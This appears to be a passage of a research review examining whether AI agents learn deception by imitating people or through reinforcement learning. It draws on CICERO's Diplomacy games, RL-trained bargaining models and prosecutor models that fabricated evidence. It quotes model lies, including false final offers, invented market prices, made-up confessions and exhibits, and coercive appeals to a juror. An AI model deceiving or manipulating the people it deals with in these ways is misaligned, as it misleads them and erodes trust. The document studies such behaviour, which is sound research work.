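The team's published example of how intents affect messages also illustrates the problem. CICERO, playing England, plans to move an army into Norway and make an aggressive move against Russia in the Barents Sea. It tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only whether an army in Norway would be a problem. Everything in the message to Russia could be true, but it leaves out the move Russia would most want to know about.

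CICERO was withholding information, as defined earlier. A model trained by imitation worded its messages, while a planner that used RL-trained models chose the attack. The team recognised that honest messages could reveal an attack to opponents, and used the filters partly to reduce that risk. Some of CICERO's silence was therefore a design choice, which none of the three views about learning covers.

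### The famous betrayals

Meta's researchers described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful" and said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues dispute both claims with examples from CICERO's game records. In each example, CICERO could have been copying human text, stating a sincere plan that it later revised, or planning a betrayal.

The easiest example to explain is a lie CICERO told about an absence. Its servers failed for ten minutes during a game, and when it returned, a player asked where it had been. CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This was almost certainly imitation, whether or not a player ever wrote that exact sentence. No move on the board called for the lie, and the model that wrote CICERO's messages was never rewarded for keeping a player's trust. It was trained on millions of messages from people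 who sometimes have to leave a game for a moment. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped CICERO by making it seem human. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that CICERO learned to tell such lies because they helped.

In another exchange, a human playing Russia asked CICERO, playing Austria, why it had broken their non-aggression agreement and attacked. CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. The planner chose the attack, but a different model wrote the explanation, and that model received the intended moves without the reasons for them. The answer is therefore better evidence of how people excuse a betrayal than of why CICERO attacked.

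In a third case CICERO, playing France, agreed with England to keep a zone free of military units, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. CICERO may well have changed its plan, since it planned again after every message and the earlier agreement did not bind the new plan. A person who did the same might also have been sincere when agreeing. England was misled either way, because CICERO didn't mention the change.

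The best candidate for a planned betrayal comes from the same game. CICERO first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend it if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't have just changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before it reassured England.

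The order of events rules out a sincere alliance that later went wrong, but it doesn't quite show that CICERO designed the reassurance to leave England exposed. The promise was about what CICERO would do if an invasion came. For later turns, the message writer used moves predicted by imitating people, which may have differed from the moves the planner would eventually choose. The betrayal could therefore have resulted from an attack that the planner favoured and a reassurance that a person would typically give, without any part of CICERO having planned the whole.

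CICERO's internal records could help settle this. If the moves given to the message writer included the defence of the North Sea when it wrote to England, but the invasion when it wrote to Germany, the two conversations were based on contradictory plans. If the moves included the invasion in both cases, the message to England would look much more like a deliberate cover for it. The distinction matters less under the functional definition of deception, since CICERO created a false belief and gained from it. It went on to win that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

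The distinction matters for the origin of tactics, though, because CICERO could make a false promise without having copied a lie or been rewarded for one. It needed only a model that makes promises the way people do and a planner that breaks them when another move scores better. CICERO fits the mixed view only loosely, because the reward applied only to its moves, not to its promises.

### How often CICERO breaks its word

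Measuring how often an agent deceives takes more than a few striking transcripts. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of CICERO. They asked the people to enter their planned moves before negotiating and to label each message they sent as a truth or a lie. They recorded CICERO's intended moves directly from the program.

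CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. To detect broken promises, the researchers trained a parser to turn messages into moves, then compared those moves with the players' final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages containing a detected broken promise |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% |
| Person to CICERO | 1.2% |
| CICERO to person | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.57% |

By this measure, CICERO broke promises less often than the human players in the same games. If its training had amplified human deceit, it should have broken them more often. But only about half of the cases the detector flagged were real, and it missed almost three in ten real cases. It also checked only for specific moves, so it would miss a false declaration of friendship or, most likely, a conditional promise like the one about the North Sea. The low rate is therefore compatible with the examples that Park and colleagues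 collected, because CICERO could be fairly reliable about its next move and still mislead its allies about the longer term.

People nevertheless suspected CICERO more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But their suspicions were poor evidence of deception. Recipients suspected 162 of the messages between people, and only five of those were among the 45 that senders had labelled as lies.

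### How often people lie

Lies that players labelled themselves give a better idea of what CICERO's human data may have contained. Denis Peskov and colleagues introduced this labelling for *Diplomacy* in 2020, with a definition of lying close to the traditional one. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a somewhat broader definition, which included hedging about an alliance. People in their study marked 318 of their 7,395 messages as lies, or 4.3%. This is higher than the rate of under 1.7% in *Should I Trust You?*, but the two studies counted different things.

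The researchers report that lies to CICERO made up 3.7% of all human messages, and lies to other people 0.6%. These figures exaggerate the difference because people sent CICERO more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. Lies made up roughly 5.3% of the messages people sent to CICERO and 2.0% of those they sent to each other. People still lied to CICERO at more than twice the rate, and the researchers suggest this was because they believed it would not hold a grudge. Human players, too, seem to adjust their deceit to how they expect a partner to respond.

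At any of these rates, lying is common enough for a model to learn it by imitation. If 2% of CICERO's 12.9 million training messages were lies, its message writer would have been trained on about 258,000 of them. This figure is only illustrative, because the players in the webDiplomacy records didn't label their lies. Still, RL isn't needed to explain how CICERO learned the language of false promises.

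### Whether talking helped CICERO win

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested how much CICERO gained from talking. They ran 180 games among copies of CICERO, in which only three of the seven players could send messages. Communication helped most when only messages about moves got through, which gained a player an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Playing as France, the easiest power, gained a player 2.8 more centres than playing as Russia.

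This suggests that CICERO won mostly through its moves. Reinforcement learning that rewarded victories would have given CICERO little reward for changing what it said in those games, truthful or not. The result may not hold among people, who might respond more to a good argument or a false promise than copies of CICERO do.

In the games with people, CICERO tried to persuade about as often as they did, in around 8% of messages, but it succeeded less often. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient made the suggested move and hadn't already planned to. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and CICERO in 10.9%. Part of this gap may come from distrust, since the players knew that they were facing a program and could identify it fairly well by the end of a game. CICERO may have been more persuasive in the 2022 league, where it played anonymously.

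In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) also separated CICERO's moves from its messages, by offering each as advice to human players over twelve games. Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves but only 6.3% of the suggested messages. Players who received both kinds of advice gained the most, while message advice alone was associated with slightly worse results.

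One of the rejected messages resembles CICERO's excuse to Russia. A player controlling Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia without warning, and Russia asked for an explanation. The system suggested feigning ignorance and telling Russia, "I thought you were lying". The player ignored the advice, asked Turkey for support and kept Warsaw. Both messages blamed the victim's expected dishonesty. Two cases can't establish a habit, but a stock human excuse explains them more simply than a strategy learned from reward.

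Researchers could test directly whether reward makes *Diplomacy* agents lie more by training the model that writes the messages on game results and counting its false promises before and after training. They have come closer to this with language models that bargain over prices.

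## Language models trained to bargain: tactics before and after RL

Researchers have to count a tactic in the same model before and after training to find out whether RL amplified it or added it. In 2026 several teams did this, at least in part, for bargaining. Their experiments show how common some tactics were before training and when reward alone was enough to make them common. They can't show what an agent would learn without human data, because the models could already haggle in English.

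### Low opening offers

Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research report the fullest figures. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on six bargaining and scheduling games with a method called SocialRL. In one game, a buyer negotiates for second-hand items from Craigslist, knowing the listing price and holding a private target price below it. The buyer scores 1 for paying the target or less, 0 for paying the listing price, and proportionally for prices in between. The buyer also scores 0 if the negotiation runs out of time.

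The buyer was first trained to imitate example negotiations and then trained with RL. For an item listed at $275 with a target of $209, the buyer's average offers at each stage work out as follows.

| | Untrained | After demonstrations | After demonstrations and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings below the target | 3% | 71% | 78% |
| First offer | $212 | $129 | $111 |
| Second offer | $232 | $189 | $161 |
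| Third offer | $236 | $204 | $194 |
| Fourth offer | $239 | $205 | $210 |
| Average score | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The untrained buyer opened at about its target and then conceded quickly. In one negotiation over a $275 item, it offered $209 and eventually accepted $275. After training, it offered $150 and then $165 for the same item, rejected $250 and bought it for $190.

Training on demonstrations accounts for nearly all of the change in opening offers but less than a third of the improvement in score. A buyer that opens at $129 and then jumps to $189 gives up much of its advantage in one step, and RL made that step smaller. The buyer probably also got better at deciding when to accept, because the two trained versions were offering about the same amount by the fourth offer.

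### What changed in the messages

Before training, the buyer revealed its target price to the seller in 52.7% of its messages and referred to market prices in 3.7%. After training on the demonstrations, it mentioned its target in 1.0% of messages and cited market prices or comparable items in 29.6%. The game gives the buyer no information about prices elsewhere, and the buyer made up some of these claims. An invented market price serves the same purpose as the bicycle buyer's invented shop, and such claims were already common before RL began.

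Hua and colleagues don't report how many of the claims were false, or how common they were after RL, so it is unclear whether RL increased their use. The model did use more pressure after RL. Phrases like "final offer" and "firm limit" appeared in about 3% of messages both before training and after training on demonstrations, but in 13.3% after RL by one count and 23% by another. The researchers don't explain the difference between the counts, and neither count separates sincere final offers from bluffs.

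The researchers conclude that demonstrations expand a model's repertoire of tactics and that RL selects the ones that work. This is close to the mixed view, but it slightly overstates what the demonstrations did. The untrained model already made low opening offers, market claims and final offers about 3% or 4% of the time, so the demonstrations also made some rare tactics more common.

RL also didn't favour the same tactics in every game. In a game where two campers divide food, water and firewood, RL without demonstrations raised firm language, such as "I require at least 2 food packages", from 1% of messages to 11%, and polite language from 16% to 59%. In the 2017 agent's game with books, hats and balls, RL alone left firm language at 2%, but the model learned to reject bad proposals and to stop giving in after a refusal. Hua and colleagues do not mention feigned interest, although the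 game suits it well.

### Who wrote the demonstrations

The Craigslist scenarios come from earlier research that also recorded people haggling. The examples used in the first stage of training seem to have come from another model rather than from those recordings, because Hua and colleagues call this stage "supervised distillation". They don't name the teacher model, though they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the teacher in a separate experiment.

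If the teacher was a model, the jump from 3% to 71% shows that a tactic passed from one model to another, and we can only infer that the tactic came from humans. The teacher's training data almost certainly included human text about low offers. Its developer probably also trained it with RL, which may have changed how often it made such offers or how extreme they were. The invented market prices could likewise be an ordinary human habit or one strengthened by the teacher's own training. We can't distinguish these possibilities by looking at a smaller model that imitates the teacher.

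Researchers could check by counting how often people in the Craigslist recordings opened below their targets, and by repeating the training with those recordings as the demonstrations. If people rarely opened below their targets and the model didn't learn the tactic from the recordings, the teacher's training would be a more likely source of the low offers.

In the separate experiment with GPT-5.2, the demonstrations included written guesses about what the other side wanted and how it would respond. A model that imitated these full demonstrations scored 0.552 on Craigslist without any RL, compared with 0.445 for one that imitated only the negotiating moves. The RL-trained buyer scored 0.583, not much higher than the first model. Good demonstrations can therefore teach much of the skill that was learned from reward in the main experiment, so a model's success after RL doesn't show that it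 needed reward to learn the skill.

### Which games teach each other

Training on Craigslist also helped the model in another bargaining game, Marketplace, where its score rose from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on Marketplace raised its Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Before training, the model's first offer as a buyer in Marketplace averaged 96% of the most it was willing to pay, and 62% of its opening messages gave away that limit or its budget. After training on Marketplace, its first offer averaged 36% and it almost stopped revealing its limit. The model had evidently learned habits that work in any haggling over price, such as starting low and keeping its limit secret.

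Training on the other games didn't produce those habits. RL on books, hats and balls left the model slightly worse at both price games. RL on a calendar game, where the agent arranges meetings at times its owner prefers, cut the model's Craigslist score to 0.167. It seems more likely that RL taught separate sets of tactics, each suited to a kind of game, than that reward for winning made the model more cunning in general, because training on one game should then have helped more consistently in the others.

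### Low offers without demonstrations

On Craigslist, RL alone failed to improve the untrained model, and Hua and colleagues blame the rarity of low openings. A larger model had no such trouble in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from Amazon's catalogue, using a fixed copy of the same model as the seller. They used neither supervised fine-tuning nor a KL penalty. The reward was

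R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, P is the price it pays and C is the seller's cost. A buyer that pays its whole budget scores 0, and one that gets the item at cost scores 1. No deal scores 0, while offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1.

The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. Within about 12 rounds of updates, or some 6,000 practice negotiations, it had learned to open very low. Between rounds 12 and 20, its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point. The buyer raised its opening offers a little over the next ten rounds, and deals recovered. From round 30 to round 60 its openings fell again, but about 90% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible still succeeded.

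The researchers call the last phase "advanced persuasion". They infer persuasion from lower offers combined with steady deals, and from reading transcripts, but they don't count persuasive statements. Better timing of concessions could produce similar numbers.

One pair of transcripts does show a change in honesty. The buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne listed at $70, which had cost the seller $23.24. Before training, the buyer offered $50 and then $56, which it truthfully called its "max budget". After training, it offered $10, $25 and finally $30, and said "I can go no higher," although it had another $26 to spend. The seller noted in its private reasoning that the buyer had capped its offer at $30, and accepted.

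This false statement meets Andon Labs' test for a lie, because the true figure was in the model's context. The model's training included no demonstrations of bargaining lies, and the reward depended only on prices and rules. But people had written many false final offers before the model was trained on any text. Without a count of such statements from the model before RL, the transcript can't show that RL added the tactic.

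### One line in the instructions

The buyer's instructions also included an example in which a buyer asks for a discount on a $15 apple, saying, "Hello, I'm tight on budget. can you sell it for 10$?" The trained model opened the cologne negotiation with nearly the same wording and the same price, writing, "Can you sell it for $10? I'm really tight on budget." The untrained model, given the same example, offered $50.

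The buyer trained without a set of demonstrations, but it always had one example to copy, and its most common opening after RL may have been copied from that example. Only the wording is clearly borrowed. Ten dollars is two thirds of the apple's price but one seventh of the cologne's, so the offer after RL was far more aggressive.

This comparison is based on one transcript. An easy way to test it more thoroughly would be to change the excuse and price in the example, then repeat the training. If the buyer opened at $10 for both a $20 book and a $400 Christmas tree, it would be copying a number. If it opened at a similar fraction of its budget each time, it would have learned to anchor and copied only the excuse.

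### Why reward was enough for one buyer and not the other

Before training, 3% of the small model's Craigslist openings were low, which is rare but not rare enough for the sampling argument alone to explain its failure. Training used 144 examples per update for up to 200 updates. If each example was a separate negotiation, the full run could have included nearly as many negotiations as the Amazon buyer's 60 larger rounds.

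A more convincing explanation is that a low opening lowers the final price only if the buyer then concedes slowly. The untrained Craigslist buyer moved almost a third of the way from its target to the listing price by its second offer. If it did the same after the occasional low opening, it would have paid about as much as usual, and RL would have done little to reinforce the opening. The demonstrations support this explanation, since they made low openings common but raised the score only modestly. If 3% of openings were low and the buyer held firm after one in twenty of those, the successful combination would appear about once in 670 negotiations.

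The two rewards also respond differently to a slightly lower opening offer. For the cologne, the Amazon buyer scores 0.18 if the seller accepts an opening offer of $50 and 0.49 if the seller accepts $40, so training could lower its opening offers gradually. The Craigslist buyer already opened at about its target, where the reward reaches its maximum, so an accepted offer of $150 scores no more than one of $209. Opening lower can help this buyer only by improving the haggling that follows, which is a much weaker signal for RL to learn from.

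The training partner probably mattered too, but it is hard to say how much for the Craigslist buyer because Hua and colleagues don't describe the seller it practised against. The Amazon buyer practised against an untrained copy of itself, which may have been an easy opponent. Against a seller played by GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, the trained buyer's average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 92% to 75%. Against a seller told to refuse almost every offer, its average reward was 0.12. Against both sellers, it still did better than every other buyer tested, including GPT-5.4, so it hadn't simply learned the weaknesses of one seller.

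### Model size and learning rate

Model size is the most obvious difference between the two buyers. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) tested the effect of size by training four Gemma 4 models as sellers, without demonstrations. Each contract covered seven to ten issues, such as price, delivery and service. The sellers trained against two OpenAI models as buyers, then negotiated with two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

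Scores run from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract. The researchers tried two learning rates, which set how much each update changes the model. At the lower rate, RL raised the smallest model's score by 0.001, which is no clear improvement, and the largest model's by 0.078. Tripling the rate increased the gain from 0.001 to 0.037 for the smallest model and from 0.023 to 0.089 for the second smallest.

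They also counted how often the seller named concrete terms in its first message, although its instructions told it to start conversationally.

| Model size, in billions of parameters | Before RL | After RL at the lower rate | After RL at three times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 4.5 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 20.7% |
| 12 | 2.4% | 35.8% | 76.6% |
| 31 | 26.0% | 75.4% | 99.7% |

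At the higher rate, the two larger sellers named about six terms in an average opening. Those terms would have given them about three quarters of the best possible result if accepted unchanged. Their final deals were worth about 0.13 less. This looks like anchoring followed by concessions.

The 12-billion-parameter model used this opening in 2.4% of negotiations before training, less often than the Craigslist buyer opened below its target. Reward alone raised the share to 76.6%, so a starting rate of 2% or 3% doesn't by itself prevent learning. The 4.5-billion-parameter model, which is close in size to the Craigslist buyer, didn't change at the lower learning rate but changed noticeably at the higher one. The Craigslist buyer might also have learned without demonstrations if Hua and colleagues had used larger updates. The Amazon buyer's learning rate was fifteen times theirs, though rates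 for different training methods are hard to compare.

The pattern supports only tentative conclusions. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model only once at each rate, and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones. They decided to count openings only after seeing the results. The 4.5-billion-parameter seller also gained the most at the higher rate, even though it opened with terms in only about a fifth of its negotiations, so the opening can't be the only source of improvement.

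Much larger updates could make even the smallest model use the tactic. At ten times the lower learning rate, the share of openings with concrete terms rose from 0.4% to 94.2%. But the seller began more than half of its messages with "I appreciate", and its messages usually contained stray fragments of code. It gained mainly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which comes from the same family as its practice buyers. In the negotiations that failed, it kept making counter-offers without conceding, much like the stubborn agents of 2017.

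The sellers' higher scores came only partly at the buyers' expense. For the two larger sellers at the lower rate, the buyers lost about nine tenths of what the sellers gained. At the higher rate, the buyers lost only about half of what the sellers gained, because the final contracts were worth more to the two sides together. So some of what RL taught was ordinary good bargaining, which doesn't require deception.

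Tabacof and Joglekar also discuss *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), in which researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model and concluded that RL improves results more effectively than making a model larger. But the study compares a single trained size with larger untrained models, so it doesn't show whether a smaller model would have learned the same tactics. In the four-size experiment, the trained 2.3-billion-parameter seller scored 0.460 at the tripled rate, below the untrained 12-billion-parameter seller's 0.525.

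RL doesn't always make a model a tougher bargainer. Tabacof and Joglekar report in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that the RL stage increased the number of deals but reduced the value the model got from them. That could easily happen if the earlier fine-tuning had left the model too stubborn.

### Honesty before and after training for profit

The scaling study's measures of success don't include honesty, and a low offer is not a lie. *Used Car Salesbots?* compares honesty directly. In each round, a buyer and a seller send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. GPT-5.2 uses the conversation and both sides' true limits to rate honesty from 0 for an outright lie about one's limit to 4 for full helpfulness. Withholding information without misleading anyone scores 2.

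Five finished models were fairly dishonest before the researchers trained anything. When only one side knew both limits, that side scored between 1.0 and 1.3. In a game where neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread and could profit at any price above $1.32. It told the buyer that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time" and later that it couldn't go below $2.30, which the buyer paid.

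Yet knowing more and misleading the other side didn't help these models on average. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer took 70% of the available gains. All five models showed the same pattern, whichever side was better informed. The uninformed side set an ambitious anchor, and the informed side moved towards it. We might therefore expect models trained with RL against such partners to learn to anchor but not to lie.

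The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own share of the gains from each trade. They trained one role at a time against a fixed, untrained partner, using two RL algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, that cap the size of updates in different ways. The results below are for games in which the trained side knew both price limits. Price changes are given as fractions of the gap between those limits.

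| Trained role | RL algorithm | Change in price | Change in the trained role's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

Honesty fell every time, although the reward did not measure it and a small KL penalty discouraged the model from moving away from its starting point. With CISPO, the trained seller's average price was higher than the most the buyer should have paid, so the untrained buyer lost money on the average deal. The share of negotiations in which the seller closed a deal also fell by 28 percentage points.

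It is less certain that the trained models made more false statements. In the salt negotiation mentioned earlier, the seller spoke vaguely of a fair price both before and after training, but its asking price rose from $5.50 to $7.00, above the buyer's limit of $6.17. The judge's honesty score for the seller fell from 2 to 0. Part of the measured fall in honesty may therefore reflect more extreme offers rather than new false statements.

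Profit also didn't rise in proportion to dishonesty. The main experiments converted each reward into a rank among 16 attempts at the same scenario. When the researchers removed this conversion from CISPO, the trained buyer kept nearly all of its extra profit, but its honesty fell by only 0.18 instead of 0.36. With GRPO, honesty fell by 0.30 instead of 0.35. The CISPO result counts against the strong form of the discovery view, in which the game itself makes deception necessary, at least for this game and these partners.

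### When buyer and seller learn together

*Used Car Salesbots?* also trained a single model to play both roles against itself, to see what happens when both sides can adapt.

Prices mostly moved in the seller's favour rather than settling at an even split. In games where neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The trained models also missed more deals than the untrained ones. With CISPO, when only the buyer knew both limits, the two sides realised 83% of the possible gains, down from 90%.

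The judge rated the jointly trained buyers as slightly more trusting than untrained ones, by about 0.15 on a five-point scale, although the theory of cheap talk predicts that buyers will learn to ignore a seller whose interests oppose theirs. Training may have ended before the buyers learned this, or they may have kept a habit of trust from human text because it hurt their results too little for training to remove it. The rating could also be misleading. Buyers trained alone became more trusting by a similar amount while getting better prices, so a high trust score doesn't necessarily mean that the seller fooled the buyer.

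These results come from one small model with its written reasoning switched off. The jointly trained model started with a shared language and the usual human associations of phrases like "fair price", whereas the selfish agents started with meaningless symbols. The model got both its language and its trust from human data, and it kept that trust through self-play.

### False quotes from finished models

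Commercial models produce clearer lies than most of these experiments do. In Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 falsely claimed that a rival supplier was charging it $1.00 per soda. But by then the model had learned from human text, and probably from demonstrations and several kinds of RL, and it was also following instructions about running a business. Any of these could have made the false claim more likely. A finished model can also mislead about which stage of training produced a tactic. The version of the Craigslist buyer saved between its two training stages shows that market claims became common with the demonstrations and final offers with RL. Someone who saw only the final version would find both invented market prices and talk of final offers, and might credit RL with both.

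Comparing a commercial model with its predecessor doesn't solve the problem, because the developer may have changed the training data, model size and rewards together. The developer could run the simulation on versions saved after each stage of training, but early versions might go bankrupt before negotiating with a second supplier. A more practical test would give every version the same conversation, ending where the first supplier refuses to sell for $1.00, and then sample its next message to the second supplier several hundred times. Counting the false quotes from each version would show the stage at which they became common.

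## Language models trained to persuade and to please

Hua and colleagues didn't count how many of the market prices cited by their Craigslist buyer were false. False claims are easier to count in a courtroom, because a trial has a fixed record of evidence. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used old trials to study what a model does when its reward depends almost entirely on changing a listener's mind.

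### Prosecutors that invented evidence

The cases came from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and date from 1674 to 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor. It received a description of the case and a list of the evidence, then argued for conviction over three rounds. A larger model played the juror. It saw the charge and the prosecutor's arguments but not the list, and after each round it reported the probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was

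r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1·f

Here μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in guilt, μ₃ is its belief after the third round, and f is a score for following the required format. The reward did not depend on truth, although the prosecutor's instructions included the line "Be honest about what you present."

The researchers used a neutral juror, which began 50% sure of guilt, and a stubborn one, which began 10% sure and had instructions to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments. They trained two prosecutors, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases for 100 updates and tested them on 100 others. Against the stubborn juror, RL raised the average shift in belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one, so both left the juror about 96% sure of guilt on average.

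The prosecutors made about one fabricated claim per game against the stubborn juror before training and more than six after it. After training, the smaller model fabricated at least one claim in nearly all of its games against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% when it trained against the neutral juror. Prosecutors have more to gain from stronger evidence when the juror is stubborn, and the real record contains a limited amount of it.

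The juror had little reason to doubt these inventions. The researchers had told it that the prosecutor might omit evidence, but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true". The juror also stayed fixed during training, so it could not learn to distrust the prosecutor. This resembles the earlier example of the agent with ten buttons and a seller who believes what buyers say.

Another copy of the juror model counted the fabrications, using the evidence list, which the juror did not have. The same model could therefore accept a claim as a juror and identify it as false when it had the list. Human reviewers checked the second copy's verdicts on 30 transcripts and agreed with 95% of them. But none of those transcripts came from the prosecutors trained on belief alone, which fabricated the most.

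### Old material, new use

In one test case, two men were accused of stealing a bag of clothes from a sailor. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and complained that the prosecution had neither an eyewitness to the theft nor a confession. In the second round, the trained 4B model produced a confession, a handwritten note that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described a surveillance video from the public house where the men had met the sailor, which no court in the collection could have had.

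The video almost certainly came from modern writing about crime. The confession is just as familiar from human stories, but its timing depended on the juror, who had just asked for one. This fits the mixed view, but it is only one transcript, and the untrained model also invented evidence and may have chosen it in the same way.

The models already fabricated about once per game, so RL could reinforce thousands of examples without having to discover the tactic. The KL penalty in training had a weight of only 0.01. By the formula given earlier, a penalty that weak would let the odds of a strategy that added 0.1 to the juror's belief multiply by about 22,000, so the penalty can have done little to keep the prosecutors near their original honesty.

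After their courtroom training, both prosecutors also fabricated substantially more claims in two settings they had not trained in, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. In one setting, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using five features such as a garage or a quiet street. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, bargaining tactics had spread only between similar games. Fabrication may have spread further because inventing a supporting fact is useful to almost any persuader with a trusting listener.

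### Which strategies moved the juror

Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutors' arguments into 42 strategies and classed 11 as misaligned, meaning they distort the facts or coerce the listener. RL raised the number of different misaligned strategies used per game by more than 25%. This increase doesn't include compliments or time pressure, which the scheme classes as acceptable.

To find out which strategies the reward favoured, the researchers collected 8,800 transcripts from the two models on the 100 test cases. The models were given their ordinary instructions, instructions to use a single named strategy, or instructions that listed every strategy as either allowed or forbidden. The researchers then measured whether the stubborn juror ended up surer of guilt when a given strategy appeared, after subtracting the average effect of each case and of each combination of model and instructions.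 They made these adjustments because some cases are easier to prove and some instructions produce better arguments overall.

RL most amplified misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe, which were also among the strategies most strongly linked to success. Logical appeals and anchoring (giving the listener a first reference point) were linked to success too. So the model could earn reward without dishonesty, and training could increase whichever of these strategies were easiest for it to use.

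Because these are correlations, the juror could be responding to the length or specificity of arguments that invent a witness, rather than to the invention itself. The correlations also come from a juror that was told that it would receive true evidence. A more suspicious juror might reward logical appeals and punish unlikely confessions, in which case the same training would have a different effect.

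### Lies or mistakes?

A model can invent a handwritten note because the note is useful, or because it has lost track of what the record contains. Wei and colleagues call the first deception and the second hallucination, and they tried to tell them apart by asking the model about its own claims. They counted an unsupported claim as deception if the model could recognise that it was unsupported, and as hallucination if the model accepted it as true.

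The researchers collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at each of three points: before training, after 50 updates and after 100. They then asked each of these versions of the model whether the claims were true. Sometimes they gave it only the case and the evidence. At other times they replayed the trial until just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt and demand a truthful answer.

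Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, whichever version of the model checked them, but later versions were worse at recognising any given set of fabrications. The models also made more errors in the middle of the trial than when asked outside it.

The prosecutors' fabrications thus became more blatant while the prosecutors became worse at spotting them. RL may have taught the models to believe their own case or, more simply, made them more likely to answer "true" to any claim. The probe used only fabricated claims, so its results fit both explanations. Including real items from the record would have helped distinguish them. Hallucination also can't be the whole cause of the misaligned strategies, because the models used them about as often after the researchers taught them to detect fabrications almost perfectly.

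The written reasoning of the trained 8B model is hard to classify as either. In a forgery case where the juror was already 92% sure, the model reasoned that it needed irrefutable evidence and listed kinds that would help, such as a handwriting expert and bank records. It then presented them to the court under exhibit numbers that didn't exist. The model never acknowledges in the printed reasoning that it is making them up, whereas a person who did this would almost certainly know they were lying.

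Reward can strengthen a false claim whether it began as a lie or a mistake, since the juror responds to both in the same way. Some of what looks like a borrowed human trick may therefore be an ordinary language-model error that happened to earn reward. Similarly, Chawla and colleagues' imitation model asked for worthless items, and feigned interest could have developed from those requests.

### "I urge you to update your belief"

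The trained prosecutors also became more coercive. They told the juror "I urge you to update your belief", or announced what its belief should now be. The prosecutor said the evidence pushed the probability of guilt to over 90% in the case of the sailor's bag, and to 98% or higher in the forgery case.

Human prosecutors urge juries to convict but seldom ask them for a posterior probability. This language probably came from the instructions, which gave the starting probability and described the listener as someone who updates a belief by Bayes' rule. The researchers also told the juror to reply with a single number between 0 and 1, and they calculated the reward from that reply. A sentence that supplies such a number gives a language model something to repeat.

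Dictating a belief to the juror may be the closest thing in the experiment to a tactic without a human model. Its parts are familiar, since people press others to change their minds and state their conclusions confidently. But the combination suits a listener that reports a number better than it suits any human audience, and a real jury might find it odd or even insulting. Nobody has tested this. Researchers could show people the same arguments with and without the sentences that dictate a belief, then repeat the comparison with model jurors that give only a verdict. If the sentences helped only with jurors that report a number, the tactic would exploit a weakness in the scoring rather than persuade better.

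### Persuading people with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. A month later, at least a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

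The researchers tried two kinds of training for persuasion. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. For the second, they trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most.

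Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.32 percentage points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding one version of the much larger GPT-4o. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance. For commercial models, the reward model added only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less, so choosing among them made less difference.

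The reward never changed the persuading model's weights. It only selected among outputs the model could already produce, as planning did in the 2017 negotiation agent. The reward could therefore improve persuasion substantially without adding any new tactics.

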